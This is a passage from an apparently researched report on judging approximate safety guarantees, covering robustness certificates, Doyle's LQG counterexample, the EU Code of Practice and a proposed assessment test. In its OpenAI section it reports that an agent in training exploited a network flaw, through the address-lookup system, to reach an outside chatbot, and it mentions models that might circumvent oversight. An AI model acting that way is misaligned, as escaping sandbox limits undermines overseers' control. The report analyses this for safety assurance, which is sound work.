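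*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that rounding errors can make a computed radius differ from the true one, and that attacks can exploit the difference even when it is very small. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) finds that certificates can also help attackers search for harmful alterations.

Loosening is easier to defend if the attacker can't aim precisely. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) consider an attacker whose chosen input then moves a small distance at random. They show that learning to resist this attacker amounts to learning with some tolerance in the radius. This perhaps describes a vandal with a sticker, because the angle and the light affect what the camera records, but it doesn't describe someone who uploads an image file and so controls every pixel.

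### What a loosened radius buys in robust learning

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) proves bi-criteria bounds for two simple types of classifier. Both choose a label by the sign of a score. In the first type, the score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and in the second it can also include products of two of them. For a given input and a size δ, the algorithm either finds an alteration of size at most γδ that changes the label or certifies that no alteration of size δ does. The size of an alteration is the largest change it makes to any single input number.

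For weighted sums, γ is 1 and the answer is exact. If the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and both inputs are 0, the attacker's best move is to lower x₁ by δ and raise x₂ by δ. This lowers the score by 5δ, so the label changes once δ exceeds 0.2.

When the score includes products such as x₁x₂, the best direction to move one input depends on the others, and finding the worst alteration is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues solve a semidefinite relaxation and use random draws to turn its solution into an alteration. The search with the 2/π factor stayed within its limits and accepted a lower score. This algorithm instead does at least as much damage to the score as the worst alteration of size δ, but it may move some inputs as far as γδ. For n inputs, γ is a constant times √(log n). The theorem does not specify the constant, but √(log n) is about 2.6 for an image of 784 pixels and 3.5 for one with 150,528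 values.

Suppose that γ is 3 and the standard covers alterations up to size 0.10. If the algorithm finds no harmful alteration, the classifier passes at the full 0.10, apart from a small chance of error that the user sets in advance. If it finds one of size 0.25, the result is undecided, because the standard does not cover alterations that large. The regulator can then run the algorithm again with δ = 0.033, where any harmful alteration it finds has a size of at most 0.10 and proves that the classifier fails. The slack never helps an unsafe classifier to pass, because it only lets the attack use larger alterations than the standard covers.

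Training can err on the unsafe side. If some classifier of the given type makes no errors at radius δ, the training method finds one that makes few errors at radius δ/γ. When γ is 3, a developer who asks for a radius of 0.10 may get only 0.033. Asking for 0.30 would correct this, as a smaller fuel budget did for the car, but only if some classifier makes no errors at 0.30. If two images with different labels differ by at most 0.5 at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 0.25 of both. No classifier can then be right about both at a radius of 0.30, although one may be at 0.10.

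Awasthi and colleagues also proved that fast training methods for the second type of classifier can't avoid such a loss. Under somewhat stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, the loss must grow with some power of log n, so it can't be kept within a constant factor.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, loosened the benchmark instead. Their methods measure errors at the required radius r, but are only guaranteed to do about as well as the best classifier at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. They argue that r is "a target that was picked somewhat arbitrarily to begin with". Ben-Tal and Nemirovski defended approximate certificates in a similar way, pointing out that engineers know their uncertainties only roughly.

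How much this concedes depends on how the best achievable error changes with the radius. Let r be 0.10 and γ be 0.2, so that the benchmark radius is 0.12. If the best classifier errs on 5 per cent of images at 0.10 and 6 per cent at 0.12, the tolerance raises the guaranteed error by about one percentage point. If the best error jumps to 40 per cent at 0.12, the guarantee is nearly useless, although γ is the same. A safety case can avoid the problem by certifying the finished network at 0.10, because the tolerance applies to how well the training method competes with others, not to whether a particular network meets the standard.

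Tolerance was originally accepted because it reduced the number of training examples needed, but that reason has weakened. The best known method without tolerance needed a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, while tolerance made the growth linear. Montasser (2026) then proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that linear growth is possible without tolerance. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) showed in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that exact robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

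Tolerance may still reduce computation. The exact methods rely on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest robust errors on a set of examples, which can itself be hard. Montasser proved that, for some classes with a VC dimension of 10, any method using this subroutine must call it at least 2,047 times. The simplest tolerant method, from the 2025 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues, calls it once and then gives each input the majority label of its surroundings. A safety case that accepts a looser requirement should state the benefit, so that someone can restore the stricter requirement if the benefit disappears.

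The slack can also be in the share of inputs that are fragile, meaning within a distance r of the boundary between two labels. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm for inputs that follow a normal distribution. The classifier it produces is nearly as accurate as the best classifier whose fragile share is at most Kr for every r, and its own fragile share is at most a constant times Kr at the same radius. If Kr is 1 per cent and the constant is 3, up to 3 per cent of inputs can be fragile.

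Lange and colleagues contrast this with a method that repairs existing classifiers without assumptions about the data. That method shrinks the guaranteed radius by a factor of √d for d input numbers, or 28 for a 784-pixel image, and no method can do much better in that setting.

An attacker who can only alter images that arrive at random would succeed against the first classifier at most 3 per cent of the time beyond its ordinary errors. This is proportional harm, and a regulator might well accept it. An attacker who can also choose the image will pick a fragile one, so the 3 per cent limit no longer applies.

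### Factors along a chain and across a sum

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if five safeguards all fail, that each fails one time in ten, and that the failures are independent. The attack then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If each of the five estimates may be too low by a factor of 1.5, the true chance may be 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times higher, or about one in 13,000. To keep the total within a factor of 1.5, each estimate would have to be within 8.4 per cent. (Independence matters far more. If one trick defeats all five safeguards, the chance is one in ten.)

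When every error is on the cautious side, the product is still a valid bound, but it may be too loose to use, as was the case with the product of eight layers' Lipschitz constants.

Errors matter much less when estimates are added. If a safety case adds the risks of several hazards and each estimate is too low by at most a factor of 1.5, the total is also too low by at most a factor of 1.5, however many hazards there are. A very loose estimate has little effect on the total if the risk is small. For example, if one hazard has an estimated risk of 0.01, within a factor of 1.1, and another has an estimated risk of 0.0001, within a factor of 10, the true total is at most 0.012, less than 1.2 times the estimated total.

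When one quantity is subtracted from another, the difference can be off by an unknown factor even if each quantity is known to within a fixed factor. Suppose a beam has a strength of 10 and an estimated load of 9, which leaves a margin of 1. If the true load may be 1.2 times the estimate, it could be 10.8, and the beam may break.

Additive errors accumulate in a sum, and later stages of a chain can magnify them. An error of 0.01 in the first of five stages grows to 0.16 if each of the other four doubles its input.

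### Doyle's counterexample

This arithmetic assumes that each part's guarantee still holds once the parts are connected. In a famous case from control theory, the guarantees did not hold.

A linear-quadratic regulator steers a machine so as to minimise a weighted total of squared deviations and squared control effort. It requires sensors that report the machine's full state, such as every position and velocity. In return, it has guaranteed margins for every machine of this kind. The machine stays stable if the strength of the control signal rises by any amount or falls to just above half, which on the low side matches the 6 decibels in the US military specification for flight control. It also stays stable if the signal's phase shifts by less than 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. (This holds for control that acts continuously. Digital controllers, which act at intervals, can have smaller margins.)

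Real sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with noise. Engineers therefore add a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state with the smallest possible average squared error. The regulator then acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. The optimal regulator and the filter together form a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. No other controller with the same measurements does better on average by the quadratic criterion that the regulator minimizes. Engineers wanted to know what margins the LQG controller had.

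Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in a three-word abstract: "There are none."

The counterexample is a machine with two state variables, one control signal u and one noisy sensor that measures x₁:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,

where w is a random disturbance of strength σ. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q is the weight on deviations. The optimal regulator multiplies the estimate of x₁ + x₂ by f = 2 + √(4 + q) and reverses its sign. The optimal filter corrects its estimates with a strength of d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

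Now suppose that the control signal acts on the machine with m times its intended strength, while the filter's calculations still assume that m is 1. The machine and filter together are stable only if every coefficient of a certain polynomial is positive. Its last coefficient is

1 + (1 − m)df,

which becomes negative as soon as m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ are large, so are f and d, and a tiny increase in strength is enough. The full polynomial gives the following limits.

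| q and σ | Increase in strength that causes instability | Decrease that causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.0096% | 0.95% |

With perfect measurements of the state, the same regulator would tolerate any increase at all, and a decrease of at least half.

The filter is the weak point because it predicts the machine's motion from the intended control strength. When the real strength differs, the predictions are wrong and the regulator responds forcefully to the error. Doyle notes that the margins shrink when designers put little weight on control effort or assume strong disturbances, although many had thought both made a design less sensitive. Machines that are stable without control can have the same problem.

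A better approximation factor would not have helped, because the regulator's guarantee was exact and its proof correct. The proof assumed measurements of the full state, and adding the filter removed that condition. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each specific design, since no theorem covers the whole class.

Engineers found ways to recover the margins. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if the machine had extra noise, which makes the filter's estimates less accurate. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample led to considerable research in the 1980s on restoring robustness.

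Adding an estimator does not always do damage. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) combines a linear-quadratic regulator for an aircraft with an observer that estimates outside disturbances. The observer adds nothing to the feedback at the control inputs, so the regulator's margins remain guaranteed there. At the yaw-rate sensor, however, the gain previously had no upper limit and can now rise by only 32 decibels, a factor of about 40.

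Fragility also increases the amount of data needed to learn a good controller. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on how far any controller learned from a given amount of data falls short of the best one. Variants of Doyle's example need a great deal of data. They also point out that some systems are not robust under any controller, so the designer may have to change the system itself.

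### Agents that are safe only apart

Developers of AI agents face the same difficulty when they connect models to each other and to tools. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a minimal example. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden capability C requires both, so the agents can reach C together but not alone. Exact safety certificates for each agent would be correct, but they would not rule out C when the agents are combined.

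*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites a proof by McCullough, which predates AI agents, that connecting two secure computer systems can produce an insecure one. It also describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for single models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, so a claim about a component means little without its context of use.

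That seems too strong for some properties. Lipschitz constants do multiply across layers, and a proof covers the connection between the layers. A safety case can combine separate guarantees when it has such a proof. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the assembled system.

### Comparing two approximate bounds

Suppose a method gives upper bounds of 8 and 10 on the harm that two systems can do, and each bound is at most 1.5 times the true value. The first system could still be more harmful than the second, even though its bound is lower. Its true harm lies between 5.33 and 8, and the second system's lies between 6.67 and 10, so the first could be at 8 and the second at 6.67. To prove that the first system is no more harmful, its bound would have to be at most 6.67.

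The factor does support the weaker claim that the first system is at most 8/6.67 = 1.2 times as harmful as the second. More generally, if a buyer picks the system with the lowest bound, that system is at most 1.5 times as harmful as the safest one on offer.

Only the second system's factor matters here, because 8 is a valid upper limit for the first, even if it is loose. The comparison still needs a lower limit for the second, which testers can establish without a theorem. If they find a case in which the second system does harm of 8 or more, the first is no more harmful than the second.

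A claim that a new AI model is no riskier than an old one has the same structure. Such claims matter when a rule gives lighter treatment to models that are similarly safe to an earlier one, as the EU's code of practice does. The developer needs a lower limit on the old model's risk and an upper limit on the new one's. Past tests and incidents can provide the lower limit, but the upper limit is much harder to get. Developers often run the same tests on both models instead, which yields two lower limits.

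If a search finds a worst case of 0.40 for the old model and 0.30 for the new one, the new model could still be worse. Even a search proven to find at least 2/π of the worst harm would show only that the new model's worst case is no higher than about 0.471. To prove that the new model is no riskier than the old one, that search would have to find nothing above about 0.25 in the new model.

Using one method for both models gives some informal support, since similar models may well produce similar errors. But a safety case should not rely heavily on this, because the same method can be much looser for one network than for another. The semidefinite Lipschitz bound, for example, was much looser at some network widths than at others.

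A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by bounding the difference between the models directly. Suppose a new network outputs 0.9 times as much as the small network from the previous section, whose output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between −1 and 1, interval bounds give upper limits of 4 for the old network and 3.6 for the new one, while the old network's true maximum is 2. These limits don't show which network has the lower maximum. But the old output is never negative, and the new output minus the old one is −0.1 times the old output, so the new output is never higher. That this approach can help is an inference from how the bounds work, and it depends on the two models being closely related.

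The comparison also has to use the right quantity. In an example from *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022), one model looks better by certified radius, but the other looks better by a more direct measure of how far the output probabilities shift.

An allowed factor also compounds when each model is compared with the one before it. If a regulator lets each new model be up to 1.5 times as risky as its predecessor, then after five new releases the latest model may be up to about 7.6 times as risky as the first, even though every release complied with the rule. Comparing each release with the same fixed baseline keeps every model within 1.5 times the baseline risk.

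## What current AI rules allow, and a test for approximate guarantees

The main AI rules in Europe and the United States don't forbid approximate guarantees, but they provide no method for judging them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, because it requires a safety margin and lists mathematical guarantees among its suggested safeguards. Six American companies have promised to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, but the promise includes no technical content.

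### Margins in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are meant to be the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to fulfil these duties, and the relevant part is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Companies may also show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2, 2026, for example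 by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

Before releasing a model, a developer who follows the Code has to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and includes a safety margin when applying them. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

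- uncertainty about the source of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment
- uncertainty about the assessment, since testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do
- uncertainty about the safeguards, since someone may get around them or switch them off

Measure 4.1 doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to choose it, and it doesn't address approximation. The error in a computed bound is a limitation of the assessment, so it would probably belong to the second kind of uncertainty. If this inference is right, a developer whose method can understate a risk by a factor of 1.5 must allow for that in the margin, unlike one whose method errs only on the cautious side.

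The Code doesn't require numerical estimates. Measure 3.4 accepts a label such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a factor such as 1.5. It also accepts ranges, which suit approximate bounds well. Suppose a cautious method shows that the chance of some harm is at most 3 per cent, and the method is proved to overstate that chance by a factor of at most 1.5. The true chance is then between 2 and 3 per cent. If a higher risk tier starts at 2.5 per cent, the developer should assume that the model has reached it.

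Measure 4.2 is more useful for undecided cases. A developer may proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable, and a certificate that falls short of the requirement does not show this, whatever its approximation factor. The developer then has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The aviation standard DO-333 similarly requires other evidence when a formal method returns "don't know".

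The Code also leaves room for fast, crude methods. According to its recitals, developers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A sound certificate that meets the requirement would seem to do this, however loose it is. If so, the developer would not also have to run a slower, more exact method.

Measure 5.1 lists eight kinds of safeguard, including techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. Developers don't have to use them, and the measure doesn't specify whether the guarantees must be exact. "High-assurance" most naturally describes how confident one can be in a claim, not how tight the bound is, so an approximate bound with a carefully checked proof could qualify. But Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards to withstand people who try to defeat them, and a guarantee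 that covers only 99 per cent of randomly chosen inputs would be poor evidence that a safeguard can do so.

Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify why the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The assumptions of a proof belong on that list. For example, a certificate for a network usually covers only one set of weights, so further training would invalidate it. If one of the listed conditions arises, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report. A developer could therefore state a guarantee's factor and assumptions in the report, although the Code doesn't specifically ask for the factor.

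Under Appendix 2, developers of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can skip the regular six-monthly update of the report and don't have to give outside evaluators the same access after release. In return, they must justify that both models meet the Code's criteria. Justifying this with computed bounds would require an upper bound on the new model's risk and a lower bound on the reference model's, as in any comparison of approximate bounds.

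The larger obstacle is the Code's scope. It applies to general-purpose models, not AI systems, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Nobody has a useful certificate for these models. The best proved factors are for linear control systems and networks with one hidden layer, and the Code leaves out most of the systems for which engineers can compute a useful certificate. A learned flight controller, for example, would fall under aviation rules.

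### OpenAI's safety reviews

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

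OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI stops the training or holds back the release. The news report mentions no numerical margin or rule for approximate evidence, so the outcome seems to depend on the reviewers' judgement.

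According to OpenAI, a central system can stop a model's output during research within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The delay occurs because the system has to recheck stored permissions. A safety case could use the 35-second figure as a bound.

On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after another two and a half hours. If the 35-second figure for a halt were too low by a factor of 1.5, a halt would take 17.5 seconds longer, which is trivial compared with those hours. The software now stops a job automatically when it detects internet access, so a person no longer has to decide. But if detection again took 15 minutes, it would take about 26 times as long as a 35-second halt.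 A safety case should therefore limit the whole time from breach to halt.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law. Its risk assessments apply mainly to models OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

### The American minimum standards

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those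 controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

As the word "internal" suggests, each company sets its own standards. The commitments are voluntary and don't specify a margin, a type of evidence or a rule for approximate guarantees. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline to finish. An auditor who received an approximate guarantee in January would have to judge it without guidance from the accord, though the companies could still include a rule for such evidence in the standards they are drafting.

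### Six questions for an assessor

The following test is a proposal that no regulator or standards body has adopted. It draws on the practice of control engineers, aviation and nuclear regulators, and verification researchers. An assessor would ask the applicant six questions about each approximate guarantee.

1. **In which direction can the value be wrong?** If it can err only on the cautious side, the assessor uses it as it stands, even if nobody knows the factor. If it can err on the unsafe side, the applicant must first correct it by a proved factor. Without a proved factor, the value is an estimate and not a guarantee.
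2. **Which property does the factor refer to?** It may be a substitute property, such as the existence of a common quadratic Lyapunov function. For a pass, that property has to imply the one the rule requires.
3. **Who can check the proof?** The applicant supplies the certificate in a form that the assessor's own software can verify. If the pass depends on the factor, the assessor also checks the theorem behind it and whether its conditions hold.
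4. **What is the measured gap for this system?** The applicant reports the best lower and upper bounds found. A wide gap doesn't matter if the requirement lies outside it. If the requirement lies inside, the result is undecided and the assessor doesn't approve the system.
5. **What does the guarantee assume about the world?** The applicant lists the assumptions, explains how someone will monitor them, and states which changes would end the approval. Each assumption needs a named person responsible for it, like the risk owners that Feakins and colleagues recommend for hazards.
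6. **What happens to the whole argument if every estimate is wrong by its full factor at once?** The applicant combines the errors and compares the result with the overall limit.

### A learned controller that passes

Suppose a drone has to hover in one place, and training in a simulator has produced a rule for braking its drift. The rule is linear and slows the drift at a rate of 0.48 per second in both horizontal directions. If z₁ and z₂ are the drift speeds in the two directions, then

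dz₁/dt = (−0.48 + u₁)z₁ + u₂z₂ and dz₂/dt = u₂z₁ + (−0.48 − u₁)z₂.

The quantity u₁ makes the braking weaker in one direction and stronger in the other, and u₂ lets drift in one direction cause drift in the other. Both may change during a flight. Flight tests indicate that each stays between −0.15 and 0.15. The standard requires a margin of 1.5 to cover wear, differences between drones and errors in the model, so the applicant must certify stability for deviations up to 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225.

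This is the earlier two-by-two matrix cube example multiplied by 0.48. The certificate reached 0.5 there, so it reaches 0.24 here, and the drone passes.

The test can err only on the side of caution. The factor of π/2 applies to the existence of a common quadratic Lyapunov function, which implies stability. The assessor can check the certificate by hand. It consists of two allowances, each 0.24 times the identity matrix. Adding the worst effect of either uncertain quantity to its allowance, or subtracting it, leaves non-negative eigenvalues of 0 and 0.48. The allowances add up to 0.48 times the identity, which equals the available braking. The measured gap is irrelevant because the requirement of 0.225 is below the certified 0.24.

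The calculation makes two assumptions that need more attention: that the motors are strong enough for the braking the rule demands, and that the drone measures its drift directly. If the drone instead estimates its drift with a filter, the applicant must certify the controller and filter together, because Doyle showed that adding a filter can remove a controller's margins. Retraining the controller suspends the approval until someone computes a new certificate.

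Finally, the assessor combines the errors. Suppose the drone is allowed to drift out of control on at most 6 flights in 10,000, and the safety case identifies three causes.

| Cause | Estimated failures per 10,000 flights | Largest understatement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drift sensor fails | 1 | factor of 2 | 2 |
| u₁ or u₂ exceeds 0.24 | 0.5 | factor of 3 | 1.5 |
| A gust is too strong for the motors | 1 | factor of 1.5 | 1.5 |
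| Total | 2.5 | factor of 2 | 5 |

The total of 5 is within the limit of 6. Adding the upper limits is safe even if the causes are connected, for example because strong gusts also disturb the sensor. The factor of π/2 doesn't appear in the table, because the certificate rules out instability for every deviation up to 0.24. The slack does put the applicant at a slight disadvantage. The true stability limit is about 0.339, so an exact calculation would let the applicant count only deviations above that, which are probably rarer.

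### A certificate that falls short

A second drone brakes at 0.40 per second and has the same two uncertain quantities. Its certificate reaches 0.20, which is below 0.225, so the assessor doesn't approve it. The assessor can conclude from the factor of π/2 only that the limit for a common Lyapunov function is between 0.20 and 0.314.

The certificate doesn't rule out a true limit of exactly 0.20, so the slack can't count towards the margin of 1.5. The applicant still has several ways to continue.

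The cheapest is an exact check of the four corners, where u₁ and u₂ are each −0.225 or 0.225. At every corner, the drift slows at a rate of at least

0.40 − 0.225 × √2 ≈ 0.082 per second.

The total z₁² + z₂² therefore falls at all four corners, and so also for every combination of deviations between them, even if the deviations change during the flight. The second drone meets the standard after all, and its true limit is about 0.283. It passes because of the new proof, without using the factor. With many more uncertain quantities, there would be too many corners to check.

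The applicant could also retrain the controller to brake harder. If it brakes at 0.45 per second, the fast certificate reaches 0.225 and the drone passes. Stronger braking may use more battery power and make the drone react more to sensor noise.

Another option is to reduce the uncertainty. A certificate of 0.20 is enough if the expected deviations are at most 0.20/1.5 ≈ 0.133. Better measurements might show that u₁ and u₂ never exceed 0.13, which would lower the requirement to 0.195. Nuclear plant owners made a similar argument about reactor power. The 0.13 limit would have to hold for every drone of this type, including worn ones. If it holds only for drones without cargo, the applicant can ask for approval to fly without cargo.

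The factor would be more useful if the certificate had reached only 0.14. No common Lyapunov function would then exist above 0.14 × 1.571 ≈ 0.22, which rules out one at 0.225. The applicant could go straight to retraining the controller or finding another kind of stability proof.

### A language model

Suppose a developer claims that a language model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and supports the claim with tests. In a simulated attack with many steps, testers get the model to complete at most 30 per cent of the steps. The developer's next risk tier begins at 50 per cent.

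The 30 per cent result fails the first question of the test for approximate guarantees because it is only a lower limit on what the model can do, and no theorem turns it into an upper limit. The measured gap runs from 30 to 100 per cent, which includes the threshold. There is also no certificate to check, and nobody has defined a serious cyberattack precisely enough for a verifier to use the definition.

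The developer may still be able to release the model, because the Code accepts other kinds of evidence. Under Measure 4.1, the margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose that users of the developer's five previous models eventually got up to a third more out of them than the testers had. The developer could then allow for the new model completing 40 per cent of the steps instead of 30, which is still below the threshold. This margin is reasonable, but it isn't a proved factor, because users might get twice as much out of the sixth model as the testers did, and it would then complete 60 per cent of the steps. The developer should call the allowance a judgement and explain what it is based on.

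Some parts of the system around a language model are simple enough to apply the six questions to. A developer might certify a small network that classifies users' requests, the time needed to halt a job, or the rules that keep a training computer off the internet. Each guarantee covers only its own part and depends on its own assumptions. For example, a proof that a firewall blocks all web traffic would not have prevented OpenAI's incident in September, because the agent got out through the system that looks up internet addresses.
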